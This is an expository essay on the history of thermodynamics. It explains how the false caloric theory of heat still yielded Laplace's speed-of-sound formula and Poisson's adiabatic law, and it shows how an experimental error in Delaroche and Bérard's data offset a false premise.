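# Correct results derived from the false caloric theory of heat

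## The caloric theory of heat and what replaced it

The caloric theory was the leading scientific account of heat from about the 1780s to the 1840s. Its adherents took heat to be a weightless fluid, caloric, that soaked into bodies, flowed from hot ones to cold ones, and never changed in total amount. In fact, heat is not a substance, and its total amount is not fixed, since rubbing two sticks together produces more of it. Yet reasoning about this fluid led Pierre-Simon Laplace to the correct formula for the speed of sound, Sadi Carnot to the theorem that limits the efficiency of every heat engine, and the brothers James and William Thomson to the prediction, soon confirmed, that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. Physicists still teach all three results. Explaining how a false theory led to them requires finding where the false idea enters each derivation, which takes some physics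 of heat and a fairly exact statement of what the caloric theorists believed.

### Heat and temperature

Temperature is how hot a body is, and a thermometer measures it. Heat is what passes from a hotter body to a colder one when they touch. A bathtub of warm water can give out a far larger quantity of heat than a cup of boiling water. Before about 1760, most writers did not clearly distinguish heat from temperature. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black distinguished them by considering ice in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, the posthumous edition of his Edinburgh courses.

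Black disputed the accepted opinion that ice at its melting point needs only a very little more heat to become water. If that were true, he pointed out, a thaw would melt whole snowfields within minutes, and the floods would "tear up and sweep away every thing". In fact, snow takes weeks to melt. It draws in heat all that time, as a hand placed on it can feel, but the water running off is no warmer than the ice was.

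*Heat* (Fenby, 1987), a history of early heat measurement, describes how Black measured the heat that melting ice absorbs. He hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed by 14°F an hour, while the ice took about ten hours to melt. If both drew heat from the room at the same rate, the ice had absorbed enough to warm the same mass of water by 140°F. Black also poured boiling water at 212°F on an equal mass of ice at 32°F, and the mixture ended up at 50°F. The hot water had cooled by 162°F and the melted ice had warmed by only 18°F, so melting the ice had taken enough heat to warm the same mass of water by the remaining 144°F. The average of his results is within about two per cent of the modern value.

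Black called the heat that melts or boils a body without warming it *latent heat*. The *specific heat* of a substance is the heat needed to warm a unit mass of it by one degree. In Black's example, mixing water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of water at 150 gives 125, but using mercury at 150 instead gives only 120. The mercury loses 30 degrees while the water gains 20, so the same quantity of heat changes the temperature of mercury more than that of an equal volume of water. Because mercury is about 13 times as dense as water, the difference is far greater for equal masses.

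The specific heat of a gas depends on whether the gas can expand as it is heated. Air that is free to expand at constant pressure takes about 1.40 times as much heat per degree as air in a rigid box. Physicists write c_p for the specific heat at constant pressure, c_v for the one at constant volume, and γ for the ratio c_p/c_v.

Two more terms will come up often. In an *adiabatic* change, no heat enters or leaves the body. Air in a bicycle pump, for example, gets hot when it is squeezed too fast for heat to escape, even though no heat has entered it. A *state function* is a quantity that depends only on a body's present condition, not on its history. A climber's altitude is similar, since it depends on where she is and not on how far she walked to get there.

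### The five claims

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier gave the theory its best-known form in *Elements of Chemistry* (1789). Heating makes bodies expand, then melt, then turn to vapour, and he found this hard to understand without "a real and material substance, or very subtle fluid" that moved between their particles and pushed them apart. He granted that the fluid might be hypothetical. He and three colleagues had named it caloric to distinguish the cause of warmth from the sensation.

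Versions of the caloric theory differed, but five claims recur. Numbering them is useful because a derivation can depend on only one of them.

1. Heat is a material fluid. It has no weight that a balance can detect, and it flows from hotter matter into colder. This explained conduction: caloric runs down a poker from the end in the fire until the temperature evens out.
2. The particles of this fluid repel each other, though ordinary matter attracts them. This explained why bodies expand on heating, since added caloric pushes their particles apart. It also explained the pressure of gases, in which the repulsion has overcome the attraction between particles of matter.
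3. Caloric is conserved. This explained mixing: whatever the hot water loses, the cold water gains.
4. A body's heat content is a state function. Air at a given pressure, volume and temperature holds a definite quantity of caloric, however it came to be in that condition. This explained why steam, on condensing, gives back just the heat that went into boiling it.
5. Caloric passes between a latent and a sensible form. Sensible caloric acts on a thermometer; latent caloric sits in the body without doing so. This explained melting and boiling, and heating by compression too: squeezing air forces latent caloric out into the sensible form, much as squeezing a wet sponge brings water to the surface.

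Claim 3 is about the total amount of caloric in the world, while claim 4 is about how much one body holds in a given condition. Together they imply that an engine does its work without using up any heat. When a body goes through a series of changes and returns to its original condition, as the steam in an engine does, it must hold as much caloric as it did at the start, by claim 4. Since no caloric can be created or destroyed along the way, by claim 3, the body must have given out exactly as much heat as it took in.

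As Fenby points out, people who thought heat was a substance and people who thought it was a motion of particles both assumed, usually without saying so, that heat was conserved. Laplace and Lavoisier discussed both hypotheses in their joint memoir of 1783. On the motion hypothesis, heat was the total *vis viva* of the particles (mass times velocity squared), which most physicists of the time also thought was conserved. The two men also stated that every change of heat in a system reverses when the system returns to its initial state, which is essentially claim 4. A physicist could therefore have given up the fluid (claim 1) and still made the errors in claims 3 and 4.

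Claim 5 did have a competitor. William Irvine, once Black's assistant, denied that any heat lay hidden in water or steam. He held that a body's capacity for heat changes when it melts or reacts, so the same amount of heat then gives it a different temperature, just as a quart of water reaches a different height in a wide jar than in a narrow one. His theory implied a temperature at which bodies would contain no heat, and one could calculate it from measured capacities. Johan Gadolin got about −1400°F from measurements on ice and water. Adair Crawford got about −1500°F from burning hydrogen and took the agreement as excellent evidence. The two results agreed by accident, and both were far below the real absolute zero, which is near −460°F. Fenby calculates that a five per cent error in the ratio of the capacities of ice and water changes the result by about thirty per cent.

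Still, the caloric theorists had decent grounds for confidence. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, credit them with explaining thermal expansion, the elasticity of gases and the drift of bodies towards equal temperature, and with the concepts of latent and specific heat. They are more critical of the account of latent caloric itself, since Black supposed that it combined with the particles of water in some way that thermometers could not detect, but did not explain how. Young (2015), in *Heat, work and subtle fluids*, adds that the theory gained prestige from Joseph Fourier's treatise of 1822, which gave equations for how heat spreads through a solid. Engineers still use those equations, which treat heat as conserved while it moves. This works because Fourier did not deal with engines, and a solid such as an iron bar does almost no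 work when it merely warms and cools.

### Heat from friction

Friction was the caloric theory's weak point. While supervising the boring of brass cannon at the Munich arsenal, Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, noticed that the gun got hot and the metal chips got even hotter. He described this in *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798). A follower of Irvine could reply that cutting the metal into chips lowers its capacity for heat, which releases the caloric it can no longer hold. To test this explanation, Rumford dropped equal weights of borings and thin sawn slips, all at 210°F, into equal amounts of water at 59½°F. Both lots of water settled at 63°F, which meant that boring had not changed the metal's capacity.

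He then had horses turn a hollow metal cylinder against a blunt borer. In half an hour, 113 pounds of metal went from 60°F to 130°F, and the rubbing wore off 837 grains of dust, about a 948th of the cylinder's weight. To supply that heat, the dust would have had to cool by more than 66,000 degrees. In another trial, he surrounded the cylinder with nearly 19 pounds of cold water, which boiled after two and a half hours. The supply of heat seemed to him inexhaustible. He argued that a material substance could not be something an isolated body can supply without limit, and the only thing he could imagine behaving this way was motion.

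"Without limit" goes further than his evidence, which covers some hours of grinding. A caloric theorist could still suppose that brass holds an enormous reserve of caloric. The capacity measurement is the stronger part of the paper because it ruled out the one specific explanation that had been offered.

In 1799 the young Humphry Davy reported melting two pieces of ice by rubbing them together. James Joule, in *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1850), considered this even more decisive because water has a larger capacity for heat than ice, so on Irvine's theory melting should have absorbed heat and could not have released any. William Thomson, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1851–52), wrote that Davy had established that heat is motion. Thomson was writing with hindsight, since very few people changed their minds for some forty years after Davy's report. Votsis and Schurz give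 a good reason for this delay, which is that the idea of heat as motion was old but nobody had yet built it into a theory that could compete.

Joule supplied the missing number. If work turns into heat, a given amount of work should produce the same amount of heat by any method. Through the 1840s he used several methods to measure how many foot-pounds of work it took to warm a pound of water by 1°F. His early electrical trials gave values between 587 and 1040, according to Young. Forcing water through narrow tubes gave 770. Compressing and expanding air gave 820, 814 and 760. Stirring liquids with a paddle-wheel gave 781.5 for water, 782.1 for sperm oil and 787.6 for mercury.

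For his 1850 paper, Joule refined the paddle-wheel experiment. Two lead weights of about 29 pounds each fell some 63 inches, turning brass paddles in a closed copper vessel of water. He wound them up and let them fall twenty times, which warmed the water by little more than half a degree Fahrenheit. But his thermometers could be read to a two-hundredth of a degree, and he ran a matching trial with the wheel at rest each time to allow for heat passing to or from the room. He arrived at 772 foot-pounds, close to the modern figure of 778. The agreement between his methods is more persuasive than the precision of the last one, since electric currents, compressed air and whale oil have little in common apart from the work that went in.

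The paddle-wheel experiment is evidence against claim 3, because the water got warmer and nothing else got colder. One of Joule's experiments on air helps show that claims 3 and 4 conflict. A litre of air at twice atmospheric pressure, in a water bath, can expand to two litres in two ways. It can rush through a stopcock into an empty vessel. Young recounts that Joule opened such a stopcock and found the temperature of the bath unchanged, so the air took in no net heat. Or it can expand slowly, doing work by pushing a piston, in which case it draws about 140 joules of heat from the bath. The air finishes at the same pressure, volume and temperature either way. So either 140 joules of heat ceased to exist on the second route, contrary to claim 3, or the same air in the same condition can hold two different amounts of heat, contrary to claim 4. In modern physics, heat is a definite quantity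 only as it enters or leaves a body.

### Energy in place of caloric

The Royal Society rejected Joule's paper on air, and he had few allies until Thomson took an interest in 1847. In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius made the correction that physicists still accept. *The Science of Energy*, a set of lecture notes on the period, explains that in his version the heat leaving an engine equals the heat entering it minus the work done. If an engine takes in 100 units of heat and does 20 units of work, a caloric theorist would expect 100 units to leave at the cold end, while Clausius would expect 80.

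The conserved quantity is energy, and that is the first law of thermodynamics: the total energy of an isolated system never changes. Heat and work are two ways of moving energy into or out of a body. If the body takes in heat Q and does work W, its internal energy U changes by

ΔU = Q − W.

U is a state function. Q and W, taken separately, are not, as the litre of air demonstrates.

Clausius stated the second law as the principle that no machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. Thomson's version is that no engine can get work out of matter by cooling it below the temperature of the coldest thing around it, and he remarked that each version follows from the other. The first law alone would allow a ship to cross the Atlantic on heat drawn from the sea, but the second law rules this out. Physicists now often state the second law as the rule that the entropy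 of an isolated system never falls. Entropy is a state function whose change in a reversible process is the heat received divided by the absolute temperature.

Claims 1 and 2 are therefore false, because there is no fluid and so no particles of it to repel each other. Votsis and Schurz observe, however, that in both the caloric and the modern explanations of expansion, more heat leads to more outward push, which leads to more volume, though in the modern one moving molecules do the pushing.

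Claim 3 fails whenever there is a net input or output of work, which Thomson thought "perfectly certain" by 1851. It holds when bodies only exchange heat. Hot and cold water in an insulated jug do almost no work, so one gains whatever energy the other loses, and Black's arithmetic needs no correction for work. The claim also gives correct results in some cases where work is done. When steam condenses in an open vessel, it shrinks about 1,600-fold, and the atmosphere does work on it by pressing in. But at constant pressure that work depends only on the initial and final volumes, so the initial and final states also determine the heat given out, and the calculations balance as they would if heat were conserved.

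Claim 4 is false in general but holds within similar limits. If the pressure or the volume stays constant throughout, the heat a body takes in depends only on its initial and final states. This is why Fenby can say that much eighteenth-century writing on heat becomes modern if one reads "energy" for "heat". The claim fails when a body can go from one state to another by different routes that yield different amounts of work, as gases in engines routinely do.

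The distinction in claim 5 still holds for melting and boiling, but the claim is wrong for a gas under compression. A substance absorbs heat as it melts or boils without its temperature rising, and releases the same heat when it freezes or condenses. The absorbed energy goes into overcoming the attraction between molecules. The air in the bicycle pump, however, had no hidden store of heat to release. The energy that warms it comes from the arm pushing the handle. A caloric theorist and a modern physicist would both predict that the air gets hot, but they would disagree about where the heat came from.

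## Laplace's formula for the speed of sound

Air heats up when it is compressed quickly, as in a bicycle pump, and this heating affects how fast sound travels. A sound wave is a series of compressed and expanded regions moving outwards from its source. Each compressed region pushes on the air ahead and compresses it in turn, so the more strongly air resists compression, the faster the wave moves.

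### Newton's formula

Isaac Newton worked out the speed of sound in his *Principia* (1687). His result was

speed = √(p/ρ),

where p is the pressure of the air and ρ is its density, the mass per unit volume. For air at 6 °C this comes to 282.42 metres per second. Members of the French Academy of Sciences timed sound in 1738 and found 337.18, so the formula is about 16 per cent too low. Newton's own figure was 979 feet per second (298 m/s), as the notes to *On the formation and propagation of pulses in ether* (2021) record, and he already knew that it was too small.

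Newton's mechanics was correct. A weak wave in any fluid travels at √(dp/dρ), where dp/dρ is the rate at which pressure rises with density, a measure of the fluid's stiffness. To find the stiffness of air, Newton in effect used Boyle's law, under which halving the volume of air doubles its pressure. Pressure is then proportional to density, and dp/dρ equals p/ρ. But Boyle's law holds only at constant temperature, so Newton implicitly assumed that the squeezed parts of a sound wave are no warmer than the stretched parts.

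Nobody saw this for more than a century. Newton suggested that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly, which shortens its travel time. Joseph-Louis Lagrange remarked that theory and experiment would agree if pressure rose as a slightly higher power of density, ρ^(1+k) instead of ρ, for a suitable k. That was true, but his only reason for adding k was that it gave the right answer.

Laplace found the reason, and in 1802 his young protégé Jean-Baptiste Biot published a first version of it. Biot took as known that air turns some latent heat into sensible heat when compressed. He assumed that the rise in temperature was proportional to the rise in density, and arrived at a speed of √((1+k)p/ρ). This has the same form as Lagrange's suggestion, and Biot could not calculate k either. A few years later, Siméon Denis Poisson followed much the same steps and worked backwards from the measured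 speed to get k = 0.4254.

Biot found some evidence of the heating without relying on the speed of sound. By 1807 he had shown that sound passes through a saturated vapour, which is on the point of condensing. If squeezing such a vapour left its temperature unchanged, some of it would turn to liquid and the pressure would not rise, so sound could not travel through it. The vapour must therefore warm up as the wave squeezes it.

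They were all explaining a discrepancy they already knew about. Almost any explanation with one adjustable number could be made to fit it, as Lagrange's exponent shows. The heating of air could be a better explanation only if someone found a way to determine k without using measurements of sound.

### Laplace's argument

Laplace supplied the missing step in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, a three-page note he read to the Academy in December 1816. He wrote that when air warms at constant pressure, only part of the caloric it receives raises its temperature. The rest becomes latent and makes the air expand. When the air is then compressed to its original volume, this latent caloric comes out again and acts on a thermometer.

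Laplace argued that the caloric released in a sound wave has no time to escape, because heat spreads through air very slowly compared with the vibrations. The compressed air therefore pushes back harder, both because its molecules are closer together and because they are hotter. Newton had accounted only for the first effect. By including the second, Laplace derived the theorem that the true speed of sound is Newton's value multiplied by the square root of γ, the ratio c_p/c_v.

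speed = √(γp/ρ)

Biot's 1+k was γ, a property of air that one could hope to measure in a laboratory.

Laplace did not publish the steps that led him from caloric to the square root in his formula. The historian Robert Fox reconstructs them in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Pierre Simon Marquis De Laplace* (2008). For example, warming air at 6 °C by about 2.8 degrees at constant pressure expands it by 1 per cent and takes 2.8 × c_p units of heat per unit of mass. The same warming at constant volume takes only 2.8 × c_v. On Laplace's view, the difference, 2.8 × (c_p − c_v), is the caloric that became latent.

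If the air is squeezed by 1 per cent too fast for heat to escape, the same quantity of caloric comes out and warms the air. Since air at a fixed volume takes c_v units of heat per degree, the temperature rises by 2.8 × (c_p − c_v)/c_v, or 2.8 × (γ − 1), which is about 1.1 degrees when γ is 1.40. The closer packing of the molecules raises the pressure by 1 per cent, as Newton thought. Warming air by 2.8 degrees in a rigid box would raise its pressure by 1 per cent, so warming it by 1.1 degrees adds 0.4 per cent, for a total of 1.4 per cent. Air in a sound wave is therefore γ times as stiff as Newton supposed. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so it is √γ times Newton's value.

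With γ = 1.40, Newton's 282.42 m/s becomes 334 m/s. Laplace did not have this value in 1816 and used 1.5, which he had calculated from faulty data on the specific heat of air.

Laplace was right that the heat cannot escape in time. *Observations on teaching first-year physics* sets this as an exercise for a note near middle C, with 256 vibrations a second. The centres of neighbouring squeezed and stretched regions are about 65 centimetres apart, and the regions change places every two thousandths of a second. In that time heat spreads about a fifth of a millimetre through air. The length of the wave matters as well as the quickness of the vibration, which Laplace gave as the only reason. At higher pitches heat has less time to spread but also less far to go, and the distance shrinks faster than the spread does. At extremely high frequencies, far above the range of human hearing, Newton's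 assumption would be the better one.

### Work in place of latent caloric

The false step in Laplace's argument is the release of latent caloric, which modern physics replaces with work done on the air. By the first law, air that warms at constant pressure needs heat to raise its internal energy and to do work pushing back its surroundings. Lautrup (2004) writes this as δQ = δU + pδV. In a rigid box the air does no work and needs less heat per degree, so c_p is larger than c_v.

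In a sound wave, the work that warms the compressed air comes from the neighbouring air, and originally from the source of the sound, such as a drum or vocal cords. Laplace thought that the extra heat stayed in the air during expansion and was released during compression. In fact, the energy left the air as work during expansion, and an equal amount returned as work during compression. Laplace therefore used the right amount of heat in his calculation, though he was wrong about where it had been before the compression.

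The two amounts are not exactly equal, and an argument that Poisson published in 1823 is a convenient way to find out how much they differ. He imagined taking a little air through three changes. It warms and expands at constant pressure, by dT′ degrees. A sudden squeeze then returns it to its first volume and warms it by a further dT. Finally it cools at constant volume until it is back where it started. Since its volume, pressure and temperature are the same as before, Poisson wrote, the heat it received is "necessarily equal to what it has lost". So

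c_p dT′ = c_v (dT + dT′), and therefore dT = (γ − 1) dT′.

That is the warming in Laplace's argument, and it leads to the same formula. The false premise is in the word "necessarily", which depends on claims 3 and 4 of the caloric theory, that heat is conserved and that heat content is a state function. In reality the air gives out slightly more heat than it took in. Its pressure rises as it is compressed, so compressing it takes a little more work than it did while expanding.

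For a 1 per cent change in volume, this excess is about a five-hundredth of the heat supplied, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to the change. In ordinary conversation the density of the air varies by less than a millionth, so the error is far too small to measure. Poisson's equation is exact in the limit of very small changes, and the speed of sound depends only on that limit.

In *A microscopic, mechanical derivation for the adiabatic gas relation*, Bellan describes how the work of compressing air warms it. A molecule moving at speed v that hits a wall approaching at a much smaller speed u bounces off at v + 2u, just as a tennis ball leaves an advancing racket faster than it arrived. As the walls close in, repeated bounces raise the molecule's speed in inverse proportion to the distance between the walls, and the gas gets hotter because its molecules are moving faster.

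The same reasoning gives the value of γ. The walls speed up a molecule in one direction only, but collisions then spread the extra energy among all the ways in which molecules can move. A single atom can move in three directions, and a molecule made of two atoms can also rotate about two axes, which makes five ways in all. If there are n ways, Bellan finds that γ = (n + 2)/n. Air is almost entirely nitrogen and oxygen, whose molecules have two atoms each, so its γ is about 7/5, or 1.40. The caloric theorists could not calculate this number and had to rely on experiments.

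### The derivation without caloric

Laplace's formula for the speed of sound follows from measurable properties of air, including its specific heats, and does not depend on either the caloric or the modern theory of heat.

Take a unit mass of air with volume v, pressure p and temperature T, and let the volume and the pressure change by small amounts dv and dp. One can make the change in two steps. First, the air expands by dv at constant pressure. Its temperature changes by (∂T/∂v)_p dv, where (∂T/∂v)_p is the rise in temperature per unit of added volume while the pressure stays fixed. By the definition of c_p, this takes c_p times as much heat. Second, the pressure changes by dp at constant volume, which by the definition of c_v takes c_v times the change in temperature. The total heat received is

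dq = c_p (∂T/∂v)_p dv + c_v (∂T/∂p)_v dp.

For air at ordinary pressures, pv = RT, where R is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. So (∂T/∂v)_p is p/R, (∂T/∂p)_v is v/R, and

dq = (c_p p dv + c_v v dp)/R.

In a sound wave no heat has time to enter or leave, so dq = 0. This gives c_v v dp = −c_p p dv, or

dp/p = −γ dv/v.

The density is 1/v, so a fall of 1 per cent in volume is a rise of 1 per cent in density, and −dv/v can be replaced by dρ/ρ:

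dp/dρ = γp/ρ.

The speed of the wave is √(dp/dρ), which is √(γp/ρ), as Laplace said.

The physics used in this derivation is the gas law, the two specific heats and the fact that heat moves slowly. The derivation does not require heat to be a fluid. It does not require heat to be conserved either, because no step compares the heat that one body loses with the heat that another gains. Nor does heat content have to be a state function, since dq is only a small amount of heat entering the air and need not add to any store there. A caloric theorist would take dq to be a change in the air's stock of caloric, and a modern physicist would deny that there is such a stock, but both would set dq to zero in a sound wave and get the same answer.

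Laplace returned to the subject in the 1820s with a theory in which particles of caloric repelled each other and the molecules of air attracted them. In *The Tragicomical History of Thermodynamics* (1980), Truesdell checked Laplace's calculations and found that the quantities describing the particles cancel out of every result about heat. Poisson had removed the particles in 1823 but kept the assumption that heat content is a state function. Truesdell shows that this assumption is also unnecessary. The earliest author he found saying so plainly was the French engineer Frédéric Reech, in 1868. Philosophers therefore still disagree about how much credit caloric deserves for Laplace's success.

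Claim 4 is unnecessary here, and it conflicts with the formula unless one makes a further assumption. If the heat in the air depended only on its volume and pressure, the two small steps above would take the same total heat whether the air expanded first or its pressure rose first. The rate at which c_p p/R changes with p would then have to equal the rate at which c_v v/R changes with v. If both specific heats are constant, these rates are c_p/R and c_v/R, so c_p would equal c_v, γ would be 1, and Laplace's formula would reduce to Newton's.

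The specific heats of air are very nearly constant under everyday conditions, and γ is 1.40. The speed of sound, combined with good measurements of specific heat, could therefore have refuted the caloric theory in the 1820s. Truesdell believes that he was the first to publish this consequence, in 1973, and that Laplace's tangled mathematics had hidden it. Laplace avoided the contradiction by letting the specific heats vary with pressure, and the best-known measurements of the time happened to support him.

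### Poisson's adiabatic law

The equation dp/p = −γ dv/v describes a very small change. If γ stays the same throughout a larger one, adding up the small changes gives ln p + γ ln v = constant, or

pv^γ = constant.

The adiabatic law, pv^γ = constant, which Poisson published in 1823, replaces Boyle's law, pv = constant, when a gas changes volume too quickly to exchange heat. Combined with pv = RT, it implies that Tv^(γ−1) is also constant. If a bicycle pump squeezes air at 20 °C to half its volume without losing any heat, the pressure rises to 2.64 times its original value, instead of doubling as it would under Boyle's law, and the air reaches about 114 °C.

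Poisson himself derived the adiabatic law from the heat content of the gas, which he took to be a state function. He showed that, if γ is constant, the heat content can depend only on p^(1/γ)/ρ. This combination therefore stays constant when no heat enters or leaves, which is the adiabatic law in another form. Truesdell names the law after both Laplace and Poisson because it follows immediately from an expression Laplace had already published. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work and a mathematical theory of the caloric* (2013) points out that the equation for adiabatic changes is the same in the caloric theory as in modern thermodynamics. Here, too, the state function was unnecessary, because the law follows directly from dq = 0.

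The adiabatic law, unlike the formula for the speed of sound, requires a constant γ. For this, Laplace and Poisson relied on experiments by Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter, which showed no change in γ between −20 and 40 °C, or between about 0.2 and 2 atmospheres.

### Measuring γ

Laplace's explanation won general acceptance well before anyone had a reliable value for γ. Experimenters of the time could not measure c_v directly, because a rigid vessel absorbs far more heat than the air inside it. Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes had unintentionally found a way around this problem. They described it in an unsuccessful entry for the Academy's 1812 prize on the specific heats of gases and published it in 1819.

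Clément and Desormes pumped a little air out of a 28-litre glass flask and let the remaining air settle at room temperature. Then they opened a tap for a moment. Air rushed in and compressed the air already inside, warming it. They shut the tap as soon as the pressure inside matched that outside. As the flask cooled to room temperature, the pressure fell part of the way back to its value before the tap was opened.

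A quick squeeze produces the first, sudden rise in pressure. At constant temperature, the same squeeze would have produced only the rise that remains after cooling. Dividing the first rise by the second gives the ratio of air's stiffness in Laplace's theory to its stiffness in Newton's, which for small changes is γ. The flask therefore tests Laplace's idea directly, without sound, by showing how much the heating stiffens air. Clément and Desormes had a different aim, but Laplace took γ from their pressures. Gay-Lussac and Welter then got a higher figure with a version of the same method, and Laplace adopted that too.

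The table gives the speed at 6 °C for each value of γ, starting from Newton's 282.42 m/s. The Academy's measurement was 337.18.

| Source of γ | γ | Speed at 6 °C (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's constant temperature | 1 | 282.4 |
| Clément and Desormes, 1819 | 1.354 | 328.6 |
| Gay-Lussac and Welter, 1822 | 1.3748 | 331.1 |
| Dulong, 1829 | 1.421 | 336.7 |
| Modern value | 1.40 | 334.2 |

The flask experiments removed most of the discrepancy, but a small one remained. In *On the Theoretical Investigation of the Velocity of Sound* (1830), Simons compared the formula with 28 shots from an experiment in the Netherlands. Gerrit Moll and Albert van Beek had fired guns simultaneously from two stations 17,669 metres apart, to cancel the effect of the wind, and had timed the gap between flash and report, which was about 52 seconds. With Gay-Lussac and Welter's γ, the calculated speed was too low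 for every shot, by about 5 m/s on average. With Pierre Louis Dulong's value of 1.421, the errors were smaller and went in both directions. Simons concluded that Dulong had brought theory much closer to the truth.

But Dulong had calculated his γ from the speed of sound, using Laplace's formula. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Sound* (1842) recounts that he first tried to find the speed from the notes of tubes filled with air. The results were lower than the speeds others had measured in the open, so he gave up on the tubes for air and used an average of the open-air measurements. Putting that γ back into the formula was bound to give the right speed, and the encyclopaedia called this "reasoning in a circle". The value was useful for other purposes, but the agreement that impressed Simons did not test Laplace's theory. The flask experiments did, and on those the formula was still about 2 per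 cent too low.

Better measurements have since removed the remaining gap. Sound travels at about 343 m/s at 20 °C, which corresponds to 335 m/s at 6 °C. Laplace's formula gives 334 m/s with γ = 7/5, the value Bellan obtains by counting the ways a molecule can move. The Academy's measurement from 1738, which Laplace was trying to match, was about 2 m/s too high.

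## The specific heat of compressed air: two errors that cancelled

When Laplace announced his formula for the speed of sound in 1816, he needed a value for γ, which is air's specific heat at constant pressure divided by its specific heat at constant volume. Nobody had yet reliably measured the specific heat at constant volume, so he calculated γ from measurements of the heat that air gives out at two different pressures. His calculation assumed that heat content is a state function, which is false, and the measurements were off by about 9 per cent. He got 1.5, fairly close to the true value of 1.40. With the same assumption, correct measurements would have given him exactly 1, and his formula would have reduced to Newton's.

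### Delaroche and Bérard's experiment

Two young physicists, François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard, made the measurements and won the prize competition that Clément and Desormes had entered without success. According to Mendoza's *Delaroche and Bérard and experimental error* (1990), other physicists accepted their 1813 results as the most accurate available, and the results influenced the study of heat for another forty years.

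Delaroche and Bérard passed a stream of hot gas through a calorimeter, a vessel of water whose rise in temperature showed how much heat the gas had given up. They mostly worked at atmospheric pressure but also tested compressed air. Truesdell quotes the details from Robert Fox's history *The Caloric Theory of Gases* (1971). They compared equal volumes of air at pressures of 74.05 and 100.58 centimetres of mercury, a ratio of 1.3583, and found that the heat given out was in the ratio 1.2396.

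Each litre of compressed air contained 1.3583 times as much air as a litre at ordinary pressure. If it gave out only 1.2396 times as much heat, then a gram of compressed air gave out 0.913 times as much as a gram of ordinary air, so compression seemed to lower the specific heat by about 9 per cent. In fact the specific heat of air hardly depends on pressure, and the ratio for equal volumes should have been 1.36.

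The figure of 1.2396 was the average of only two runs, which gave 1.2127 and 1.2665. Fox thinks this gap should have made Delaroche and Bérard suspicious, but they extended the result to other pressures and to all gases. He suspects they trusted it because they expected compression to reduce air's capacity for heat. If it did, the air could not hold all its caloric in latent form, and the surplus would warm it, which would explain why a bicycle pump gets hot. The caloric theory made the wrong result look reasonable, although it did not predict how large the reduction should be.

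The earliest critic Truesdell found was John Herapath, an Englishman who argued that heat is motion and whom his contemporaries regarded as a crank. In a footnote to his translation of a paper by Poisson, Herapath doubted that experiments with currents of air could be very accurate.

### How Laplace calculated γ

Laplace assumed, "like many physicists", that the heat in a quantity of air at constant pressure is proportional to its volume. At a given pressure, a litre of air would then hold the same amount of caloric whether it was hot or cold, because warming the air would increase its caloric and its volume in the same proportion.

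Suppose a litre of air at atmospheric pressure holds 100 units of caloric and is warmed at constant pressure until it expands by 36 per cent. By Laplace's assumption, its caloric also increases by 36 per cent, so the warming takes 36 units.

If the same litre starts at its original temperature and warms by the same number of degrees in a rigid box, its pressure rises by 36 per cent. Laplace could use the experiment to find how much caloric it then holds. When equal volumes of air cool through the same range of temperature, each at its own constant pressure, they shrink by the same fraction and so, on his assumption, lose the same fraction of their caloric. The compressed air had lost 1.24 times as much caloric as the ordinary air, so it must have held 1.24 times as much to begin with. A litre of air at 1.36 atmospheres therefore holds 124 units, and the warming in the box took 24.

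The same rise in temperature thus takes 36 units at constant pressure and 24 at constant volume, and γ is 36/24, or 1.5. Laplace's rule, in general, is

γ = (fractional rise in pressure) / (fractional rise in the heat given out by equal volumes).

The mistake is in the figure of 124 units, which Laplace found from air cooling at constant pressure and applied to air that had warmed up in a rigid box. This would be legitimate if heat content were a state function, because the volume and pressure are the same. But air shrinks as it cools at constant pressure, so the surroundings do work on it. Some of the heat it gives out comes from that work, but Laplace counted all of it as caloric that the air had contained.

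Laplace multiplied Newton's 282.42 metres per second by √1.5 and reported a speed of 345.45. The product is 345.9, but the unrounded measurements give 345.4, so he may have worked from those. The measured speed was 337.18, and he thought experimental uncertainty might account for the difference. He wrote that the smallness of the difference "unarguably establishes" that latent heat was what Newton had left out.

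Laplace's evidence was much weaker than that. The rule divides by the heat ratio minus 1, so a small error in the ratio has a large effect on γ. One of Delaroche and Bérard's two runs gives a γ of 1.68 and a speed of sound of 367 m/s, and the other gives 1.34 and 327 m/s. Laplace recognised that his value was provisional. He asked physicists to measure γ directly, and suggested that the speed of sound might be the most accurate way to find it. He calculated a γ of 1.4254 from the measured speed.

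### The same calculation with correct data

If Delaroche and Bérard had measured the heat correctly, they would have found a ratio of 1.36. By Laplace's reasoning, the litre of air in the box would then have held 136 units of caloric. Warming it would have taken 36 units, the same as at constant pressure, so γ would have been 1 and the speed of sound Newton's 282.42 m/s.

This does not depend on the particular pressures. If the specific heat at constant pressure, c_p, never changes, the quantity Laplace was calculating is c_p times the absolute temperature, so a given rise in temperature adds the same amount to it whether or not the air can expand. Physicists now call this quantity enthalpy. It is a state function, and its increase equals the heat the air receives at constant pressure but exceeds the heat the air receives in a rigid box. Laplace in effect used enthalpy for both kinds of warming,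 which removes the difference between c_p and c_v that he was trying to find.

The experimental error restored the difference because it happened to be in the right direction, and of about the right size, to offset the false premise. Only the number that Laplace put into the formula for the speed of sound, and therefore the apparent confirmation in 1816, depended on this coincidence. The formula itself follows from the definitions of the specific heats, regardless of what heat is.

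### Laplace's law of specific heat

By the 1820s Laplace had a better value for γ, from Gay-Lussac and Welter's flask experiments, and he believed it was the same at all pressures. He and Poisson could then reverse the argument and calculate how specific heat depends on pressure.

Let f be the caloric in a litre of air at pressure p. For a very small change in pressure, the rule for γ becomes

df/f = (1/γ) dp/p.

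If γ is constant, adding up the small changes makes f proportional to p^(1/γ). The heat that a litre of air gives out on cooling is proportional to f, and at a given temperature the mass of air in the litre is proportional to p. The specific heat, which is the heat per unit mass, is therefore proportional to f/p:

c_p ∝ p^(1/γ − 1).

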